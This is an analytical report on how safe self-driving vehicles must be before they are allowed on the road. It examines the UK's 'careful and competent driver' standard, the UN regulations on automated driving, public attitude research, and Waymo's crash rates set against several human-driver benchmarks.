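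The first of these arguments is weaker than it sounds, because many current deaths involve drivers who were drunk, speeding or on the phone, and a fleet that only matched careful drivers would avoid those deaths. The argument about what machines can do is harder to answer. One respondent noted that courts regard 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a human driver to notice and respond to a hazard. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 21 metres in that time, and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 13 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, a careful driver will hit them at about 25 miles per hour. An automated car that responded in half a second would stop about five metres short of the pedestrian.

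Suppose the maker could build that car but sells one that takes 1.6 seconds, perhaps because the slower computer is cheaper. The car does as well as the careful driver here, and the pedestrian is still hit. A baseline set by human reflexes permits this injury even though the maker could have prevented it. Unlike the careful-driver standard, an effort-based rule such as ALARP, which requires makers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, would take the cost of the faster computer into account.

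The Department for Transport gives several reasons for refusing a higher standard, one of which is that nobody has defined it. When the department asked what driving better than careful and competent would look like, many answers repeated behaviour that people had already listed as careful and competent. A stricter British rule would also add to manufacturers' obligations under the new UN regulation, which would slow authorisation and delay the expected safety benefits. One respondent feared that overcautious cars would provoke nearby human drivers to drive more aggressively.

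The lack of a definition is the least convincing of these reasons. The department has not precisely defined the careful driver either, and a regulator who wanted more could ask for a response within a stated time in a stated situation, as the 1.6-second example shows. The argument from delay is more serious. If the cars on offer are already much safer than the drivers they would replace, every month spent on extra paperwork leads to deaths that the cars would have prevented. The number depends on how quickly the cars improve and spread, which RAND researchers have tried to simulate.

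### The refusal to set a number

Some people asked for a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance similar to that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this too. Britain has no large self-driving fleets, so for some years there will be too little data for statistically significant results. Crash rates differ between types of road, local figures are unreliable because some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and a benchmark could be set so high that nobody reaches it. Casualty figures also come too late to help the transport secretary decide whether to authorise a vehicle, because it won't yet have a crash record on British roads.

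In 2023, nearly 30,000 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about one person for every 11 million miles. By the rule of three, if a fleet drove 33 million miles without such a casualty, that would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it was safer than the average. A thousand taxis that each drove 300 miles a day would cover that distance in under four months.

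That is the best case. A fleet twice as safe as the average would still have an expected 1.5 casualties over 33 million miles, and only a 22% chance of having none. A test that a good fleet would probably pass needs several times that distance, which would take a thousand taxis a year or two. Comparing the taxis with careful drivers on the same city streets would take even longer.

The department is therefore right that the first authorisations cannot be decided by a number, but its case is weaker for the annual reports. The Act requires the transport secretary to assess whether authorised vehicles are as safe as careful drivers and whether the roads are safer because of them. Both questions are about harm per mile, so answering them will require a benchmark. The draft adds no outcome measures to the two in the Act and leaves the choice of benchmark for later, when companies with vehicles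 on the road will have a direct interest in it.

A benchmark chosen now would also need revising. In January 2026, the government set a target of cutting deaths and serious injuries on British roads by 65% by 2035. If the country reaches that target and traffic stays the same, the average casualty rate per mile will fall to 35% of today's level. A fleet that causes half as many casualties per mile as today's average driver would then cause over 40% more than the new average. Respondents to the call for evidence similarly asked for a standard that the government reassesses regularly.

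### Does good driving mean fewer casualties?

The Department for Transport has no number to apply, so it proposes to judge behaviour. Most people who responded to its call for evidence described what a careful and competent driver does, and the department sorted their answers into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs British driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise definition for automated lane keeping, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

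The department bases its plan on the inference that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve.

Experience with human drivers gives some reason to doubt that showing an examiner the required behaviour ensures safety. Everyone with a full licence has done so, yet crash rates among licence holders vary widely. Respondents to the call for evidence said that drivers aged 17 to 24 are involved in 20% of collisions, and that men under 24 are four times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as drivers aged 25 or over. The department's research found that new drivers become significantly safer in the months after they pass. The comparison with machines is limited, because a teenager who drove well for an examiner can drive badly to impress friends, and a machine running the same software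 that was tested has no such incentive.

Its weakness is that a car may fail in situations the examiner never sees. If a fault makes a car misjudge a hazard once every 100,000 miles, and one in ten of those errors seriously injures somebody, the car will seriously injure one person per million miles, about eleven times the British average. An examiner who watched it drive 1,000 miles would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A short test is enough for human drivers because a person who handles one roundabout sensibly will probably handle the next. Several respondents to the Department for Transport doubted that this holds for machines. They expected machines to vary less than human drivers do, so that a car might be consistently wrong in certain situations, and they feared that it might not recognise when it had misunderstood one.

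Simulation lets a company run the car through millions of miles of virtual traffic, but it tests only hazards that someone thought to include or that appeared in the recorded driving used to build it. Behavioural tests can therefore keep a car that drives badly in ordinary traffic off the road, but they can't show that its rare failures are rare enough. For rare failures, achieving the outcomes in the Act depends on monitoring cars once they are on the road and on a regulator prepared to withdraw them.

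One advantage of judging behaviour over counting casualties is that it works from the first day. An inspector can look at a single near miss, ask what a careful driver would have done and demand a correction before anyone gets hurt. ITS UK is an association of transport technology companies, which stand to gain from a flexible standard. Even so, its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which broadly supports the draft principles, asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

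### The UN regulations of June 2026

Britain wants its rules to match international ones. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two instruments on automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. It adopted two because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which countries that apply the same regulation accept vehicle types approved by each other's authorities. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, in which countries write common technical rules into their own law. The United States works through the 1998 agreement because it is not part of the 1958 system and does not approve vehicle types in advance.

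The two texts take effect in different ways. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the treaty notice gives a later date for Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation becomes binding six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them have objected by then. Countries may agree to the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date.

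Global Technical Regulation 26 has no comparable start date for drivers or manufacturers. The vote in June established it, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Countries that voted for it must now put it through their own law-making procedures before it binds anyone. When a UN working party discussed the draft in January, the American representative said the United States would publish it for public comment. The Chinese representative described a national regulation that was based on the draft but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The common text may therefore lead to different requirements in different markets.

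Regulation 185 combines two tests. The system's level of safety must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Department for Transport. The manufacturer must also show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard on electronic faults, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

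The second test matters when a car is safe on average but has a serious fault. In the University of York's example, a car tends to drive into highway workers but rarely meets any. It might cause no more total harm than careful drivers and still carry an unreasonable risk, because the maker could have removed the fault. The regulation can therefore cover part of what a purely comparative baseline leaves out. But some respondents to the British call for evidence found "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to apply, and possibly inconsistent with the Act, which uses the term "acceptably safe".

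The manufacturer presents a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the car will not hit a pedestrian who crosses an unlit road at night. The argument would be that the sensors detect a person in dark clothing early enough for the car to stop from any speed it is allowed to drive on such a road. As evidence, the manufacturer could submit track tests with dummies, simulations that vary the pedestrian's speed and clothing, and recordings from public roads. The regulation calls for all three kinds of testing, and manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. An auditor checks the manufacturer's safety management, and after approval the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report how they perform.

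This procedure does not specify how safe a competent and careful driver is. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft prescribes no single performance metric. The manufacturer proposes a comparison that suits its vehicle, and the authority accepts or rejects it. Companies could therefore compare their vehicles with different human drivers, and authorities could disagree about whether those comparisons were fair.

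Manufacturers see this as a strength. The British technology trade association techUK argues that no single metric will work for every vehicle in every setting, which is reasonable because a motorway lorry and a city taxi face different hazards. It also argues that direct comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be "largely ineffective" until automated vehicles are as widespread as human-driven ones. That condition is too strict, because a fleet confined to one city can be compared with human drivers in the same city once it has covered enough miles. If regulators waited until half the cars in the country drove themselves, the results would come too late to affect the decision. Critics in the call for evidence, however, objected that the system relies too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, with too little independent scrutiny.

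### The careful driver as a formula

An earlier UN rule went further and put numbers on the competent and careful driver. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without the driver having to watch the road. The main danger it deals with is another car that cuts in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, measured when the other car enters the lane, is more than

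v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed between the two cars in metres per second. The first term is the time margin needed to lose that difference by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take hold. The rule also assumes that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster, or 36 kilometres per hour, it must avoid every collision where it has more than 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres. At twice the difference in speed, the gap is about 40 metres.

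Guidance attached to the regulation uses a simulated human driver to decide which crashes an automated system should prevent. The simulated driver notices another car once it has moved 0.375 metres sideways, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 metres per second squared. The automated system must avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided, and all other crashes count as unpreventable.

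With these values and a speed difference of 36 kilometres per hour, the simulated driver must notice the other car at least 21 metres away to avoid hitting it. An automated system with the same brakes that began to brake after 0.4 seconds in total would need 13.5 metres. At a gap of 17 metres, the simulated driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 28 kilometres per hour. The faster system would avoid the collision, but under the guidance a slower system that crashed would be excused.

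The result is also sensitive to the values chosen. Cutting the simulated driver's delay from 0.75 to 0.5 seconds would shorten the required gap by 2.5 metres, and systems would have to prevent many crashes that are now excused. A formula like this makes the baseline easy to check, because two laboratories will get the same answer. But the baseline is right only if real careful drivers respond as the simulated driver does, and testing that requires recordings of real near misses.

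A more basic difference is that a careful person often anticipates a cut-in, and the simulated driver, though alert and quick, does not. Anticipation is among the first things people mention when asked to describe good driving. An experienced motorist who sees a driver in the next lane closing up behind a lorry and glancing at the mirror will ease off before anyone changes lane. The simulated driver keeps its speed until the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways. A later amendment added a second model that brakes gently as soon as the gap begins to look unsafe, which is closer to what people do.

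### What people say they want

The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops to find out what the public understands by "careful and competent". One workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers were held in each of three places: Leicester, Stirling and the area around the Norfolk village of Acle. The 84 participants talked to an expert, saw casualty figures and discussed how a car should behave in various situations. The results are in the department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026).

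| Is careful and competent a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles? | Before the workshops (87 people) | After the workshops (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support nearly doubled after the organisers showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving, as a "golden standard". Participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood it this way, and the researchers acknowledge that the words alone might have drawn less support. Some people had taken the phrase to mean an ordinary driver. One thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the cars to match or beat the top 5%.

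The groups also expected a great deal of a careful and competent driver. When the organisers described a crash and asked whether anything excused it, participants rarely found an excuse and said that such a driver would have avoided it. The researchers recommend criteria that equate the standard with the very best drivers. The consultation document promises only a higher standard than that of the average driver, and that average includes impaired and distracted drivers. The two readings could lead to very different numbers of crashes, and the 72.6% who approved were responding to the more demanding one.

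A non-driver in Leicester did not demand perfection, arguing that people allow human drivers some leniency and should give automated cars the same chance. But non-drivers in Norfolk clearly resisted using human driving as the measure. They drew analogies with human professionals such as surgeons to argue that automated systems should exceed human standards rather than copy them.

Even people who accept the comparison may misjudge how safe human drivers are. DG Cities, a consultancy that helped run the workshops, had earlier surveyed people on how many were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Its report *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* found that 92% guessed too low, and that the average guess was 11,402, less than half the true figure. Someone who thinks roads are more than twice as safe as they are will take "as safe as a human driver" as a much stronger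 promise than it is.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people directly what levels of risk they would accept. Some judged self-driving vehicles at various accident rates, and others judged human-driven ones. The researchers then compared the rates that equal shares of each group would accept. To be tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about one hundredth of the present one.

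A fleet that only matched careful drivers would probably fall short of the lower of these two demands. Removing drink-driving deaths from the American death rate, for instance, lowers it by a little over a quarter, whereas a fourfold improvement would require a cut of three quarters. Waymo's American robotaxis, with a reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, would meet the fourfold demand but not the hundredfold one. It is also easy to demand this much safety in a survey, since nobody in the sample had to give up a ride, pay more for a safer car or accept the deaths that waiting for it might cause.

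People demand very safe automated cars partly because of how they rate their own driving. Most motorists believe that they drive better than average, so a car that is exactly as safe as the average driver seems less safe to them than driving themselves. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan examined this effect in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021 as *How safe is safe enough?* They found that overconfidence, together with a general distrust of algorithms, made people unwilling to use automated cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. Attempts to correct these biases had little success.

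A few hours of discussion changed many minds in the workshops, which seems to be evidence for the opposite view. But participants were judging a rule for other people's vehicles, and accepting such a rule is easier than riding in an automated vehicle. Many of the drivers who took part were still reluctant to use an automated bus straight away and wanted to see data first.

The regulator can do little about motorists' overconfidence, which would be an odd reason on its own to make cars safer, but it can do something about trust. When the researchers asked which single type of evidence would best convince people that an automated vehicle was safe, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world figures on crashes and injuries, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants also distrusted information directly from manufacturers,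 who write the safety case under the UN regulation.

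## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

The British government has put off choosing a crash benchmark until self-driving vehicles are on its roads. In the United States, Waymo already runs enough robotaxis to show how much the choice matters. The company, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, publishes its mileage and crashes, along with estimates of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Its latest figures as of late November run through the end of June 2026, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

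| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo had three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, while its percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 58. For a count of three, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than 58. The true count may be slightly higher, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

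The counts include crashes that Waymo's cars did nothing to cause. According to a federal crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding SUV ran into a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The human figures also include drivers who were not at fault, so the comparison doesn't require assigning fault in thousands of crashes.

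### Building the human benchmark

Waymo knows how far its cars have driven and has to report their crashes to the federal government. Nobody has such complete records for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) estimates human crash rates from police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo's published comparison follows the same method.

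A human crash rate can be based on crashes or on crashed vehicles, and a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers look about 75% worse.

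The analysts then limit the human data to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles without a human driver. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the human crash rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. To correct for this, the analysts divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. They do not make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate that may not fit its cities, and that the estimate's margin of error is hard to calculate.

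The last step adjusts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average for the city is

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6.

If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, human drivers on the same streets would average

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1.

A fleet with a crash rate of 2.0 would be worse than the city's drivers by the first figure and much better by the second. Waymo uses the second kind of figure. It divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's mileage there.

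Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day, because the estimates of human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates tend to be higher late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. In other tests, Waymo compares its cars with a simulated driver who is always attentive, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for that driver because it lacks the mileage data that the British standard would also need.

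### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, accounted for unreported crashes by removing the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than by adding an estimate to the human count (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After merging duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads or under manual control, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to the costly sensors that ordinary cars don't have. They answered yes or maybe for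 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

Over 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 3% higher, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.

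The institute's 35% reduction for San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Part of the difference is that the 35% covers all police-reportable crashes, while the institute's figures for injury crashes alone give a reduction of 76%. The rest comes largely from the two sources' human benchmarks, which differ far more in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. In the table, the corrected column divides the institute's rate by 0.68, as Waymo does.

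| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate, corrected | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the corrected rate. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets its cars use most. San Francisco is the safest of the four cities for human drivers in the institute's figures and the most dangerous in Waymo's.

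Teoh and colleagues concede that Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County during their study, so the local benchmark is probably the closer match. But the size of a reported reduction can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. With the institute's uncorrected rates, weighted by Waymo's mileage in the four cities, the human benchmark falls to about 1.44 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is then 54% lower, instead of 82%, even though this comparison strongly disfavors Waymo because companies must report every alleged injury and ordinary drivers often report none.

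### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims can be used to check Waymo's safety record without relying on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied third-party claims for damage or injury. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles (recounted in Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). These rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than those for human-driven vehicles in the same areas.

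The study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This is a harder comparison because newer cars often brake automatically and warn drivers who drift out of their lane, so a robotaxi could have fewer claims than the average car just because it is newer. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars. Working back from these percentages, the newer cars would have had about 64 property claims and 20 injury claims over that distance, compared with about 75 and 25 for the average human-driven vehicle. Newer equipment therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

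Two injury claims is a small count, but the upper end of its 95% interval is 7.2, still 64% below 20. The more serious limitation is that a liability claim depends on somebody holding the insured driver responsible, so the method mostly leaves out crashes in which another driver was to blame. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, cites paid insurance claims as an example of a baseline that companies have an incentive to cherry-pick. That objection is weaker here because the police-report comparisons, which count crashes regardless of fault, also show large reductions.

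### What the miles can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. As a rough comparison, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles at the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

The institute's data provide a closer match. In the four cities, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, counting each vehicle separately. Over Waymo's mileage this gives

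271.3 million × 4,895 / 222 billion = 6.0.

The figure is twice the national one partly because a two-car collision that kills one person counts as two involvements but one death. Six is the better comparison for a fleet whose record includes every fatal crash its vehicles are in.

Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by June 2026. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rear-ended an empty Waymo. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) relays the company's account that its car was yielding to a pedestrian and that, less than a second after the collision, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, came after the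 period Waymo's data cover. Police there said a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and had three such crashes by June 2026, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is missing. If human drivers would average six fatal crashes, they would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. That suggests a lower rate for Waymo but doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

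The expected figure of six fatal crashes is probably too high as well, because Waymo's routes seem to include fewer fast roads, where crashes are more often fatal. In the institute's study, nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's happened where the limit was above 45, compared with 20% of the human ones. The human data also include lorries and motorcycles, whose riders die far more often.

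*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, uses the rule of three to estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The 2025 death rate gives a similar figure of 270 million. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but with at least one death. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticises Kalra and Paddock for not mentioning the earlier work of Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini.

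Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, usually takes much longer. Let D be the number of deaths expected at the human rate and q the fleet's true rate as a share of the human one. The fleet should then have qD deaths, with a random spread of about √(qD). For a good chance (80%) of a result that is significant at the 95% level, the gap between D and qD must be about 2.5 times that spread:

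(1 − q)D = 2.5 × √(qD), so D = 6.2 × q / (1 − q)².

If the fleet causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, q is 0.8 and D is about 124, which takes 11 billion miles at the national rate. If it causes half as many, D is about 12, which takes 1.1 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 1.1 billion miles around 2030 but would need more than fifty years to reach 11 billion. The notes to the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* describe Waymo's safety claims as lacking about a billion miles of data. That is a fair estimate for deaths, but the records for injuries and airbag deployments are already long enough for a comparison.

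Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat the fatal mistakes people make. But simulating human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, which are the mistakes regulators know least about.

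### Empty cars

Unlike human-driven cars, robotaxis often have nobody inside who could be hurt in a crash. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined driverless crashes from several companies and found that the car was empty in 87 of the 167 (52%) that could be compared with human crashes. Somebody was hurt in 14% of the crashes with an empty car, 44% of those with passengers, and 66% of the human crashes. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes with injuries to the empty cars.

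The institute found the same pattern at Waymo. Its comparison covered 64 cars that had crashed. Of the 31 empty cars, 25 were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 cars carrying passengers.

Whether this is a flaw depends on who is using the rate. For a city that wants fewer people in hospital, it isn't, because a crash with an empty car is less harmful. But a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver will never be in an empty car, so for them the published rate looks too favourable. Jang's figures allow a rough correction. If every car had carried passengers, 44% of crashes would have caused an injury instead of 28%, which is 1.56 times as high. Multiplying Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by 1.56 gives 1.04, which is still 72% below its human benchmark.

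Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is strong evidence that empty cars are not the main reason for the drop in injury crashes. The correction above may be too large, since cars carrying passengers travel at different times and on different routes from cars returning to a depot.

Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty and when low fares attract extra trips. But at an injury rate 82% below that of human drivers, these added miles would cancel the safety benefit only if they made up more than four fifths of Waymo's driving.

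### New software and new cities

The 271.3 million miles come from a series of different systems. Koopman argues that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in where the cars operate could invalidate the earlier experience. Insurers have the same difficulty because, as Jang notes, a new release can change a fleet's risk overnight, while a population of human drivers changes slowly.

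Waymo's crash record can't show whether any one software release is safe. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove nearly four million miles a week, which at its average rate would result in two or three injury crashes. A release that doubled that rate would cause about five a week. But at the normal rate, five or more would occur by chance in about one week in eight, so a single bad week would prove little. Averaging many releases makes a dangerous one even harder to detect, because one bad month barely changes a total collected over years.

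Waymo defends the averaging by saying that splitting the miles into smaller parts would weaken the statistics, and that researchers have long grouped different makers' automatic brakes in the same way. It uses separate tests to approve each release, then uses the crash record to check whether those tests work. It states that the record is not meant to establish what is "safe enough". This approach is sensible, but outsiders can see the crash record and not all of the tests behind a release.

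The record so far shows no sign that updates have made the cars worse. In the institute's study, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The total also gives most weight to recent software. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and more than a third of the miles in the June total were driven in the six months after that.

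Atlanta tested whether Waymo's results carry over to a new city. Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark after 5.4 million miles, and 87% fewer by June 2026, after 8.6 million. It had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have had only about two over 8.6 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

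All five cities have mild winters, and Waymo acknowledges that neither its own data nor the human benchmark covers appreciable snow. For insurers setting a price in a new city, Jang fitted a model to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. The model combines each city's own record with the average of the others:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × average.

The weight Z on a city's own data ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of the estimate came from elsewhere, even in cities where Waymo had driven for years. A city with no robotaxis yet has a weight of zero.

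Larger fleets may also fail in new ways. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn rare events into real problems, because events that never happen in a fleet of ten cars happen regularly in a fleet of a thousand. Crash rates per mile are also a poor measure of faults that stop many cars at once.

### One company's numbers

All these rates depend on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Other operators do not release comparable figures, and no national rule requires them to. The study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 41 driverless crashes of the kind a person might have reported to the police for Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can tell whether that number is high or low. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's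 president, David Harkey, says the results show that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale", but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Operators also write the crash descriptions and often black out parts of them. Jang used a language model to read these descriptions and compared its answers with the structured data in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these from the text, because its answers tended to follow the company's account. Jang therefore relied on the damage data to study which vehicle struck the other.

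With those data, Jang could include companies that publish no mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck other vehicles about one eighth as often as they were struck, while for human drivers the two are equally common. The institute found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the second result could still be due to chance. For Waymo, these results don't support the explanation that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other cars to hit them.

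Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes that a robotaxi causes without being touched, such as when it stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other. Police reports do not count an untouched car among the vehicles involved. This rule treats robotaxis and human drivers alike, which is fair, but it means the comparison cannot show whether robotaxis provoke such crashes more often than human drivers do.

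Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated and says it will be years before anyone knows the overall statistics at large scale. He accepts comparing robotaxis with human drivers, but not on net statistics alone, and expects society to judge robotaxis incident by incident. For injuries, he is only partly right that the claims are overstated. The reduction could be closer to 54% than 82% if one rejects Waymo's adjustments, but the error would have to be much larger for the cars to be as dangerous as the average driver. His claim that the results would not apply to other companies is better supported.

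A test at Mcity, the University of Michigan's proving ground, shows how different another system can be. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source driving system that many researchers use. They built a simulated copy of Mcity's streets with virtual human drivers. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. To need far fewer simulated miles than waiting for rare events would take, they made dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles far more common than in real traffic and corrected for this in the results. For example, if a risky cut-in happens a thousand times as often as in reality, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

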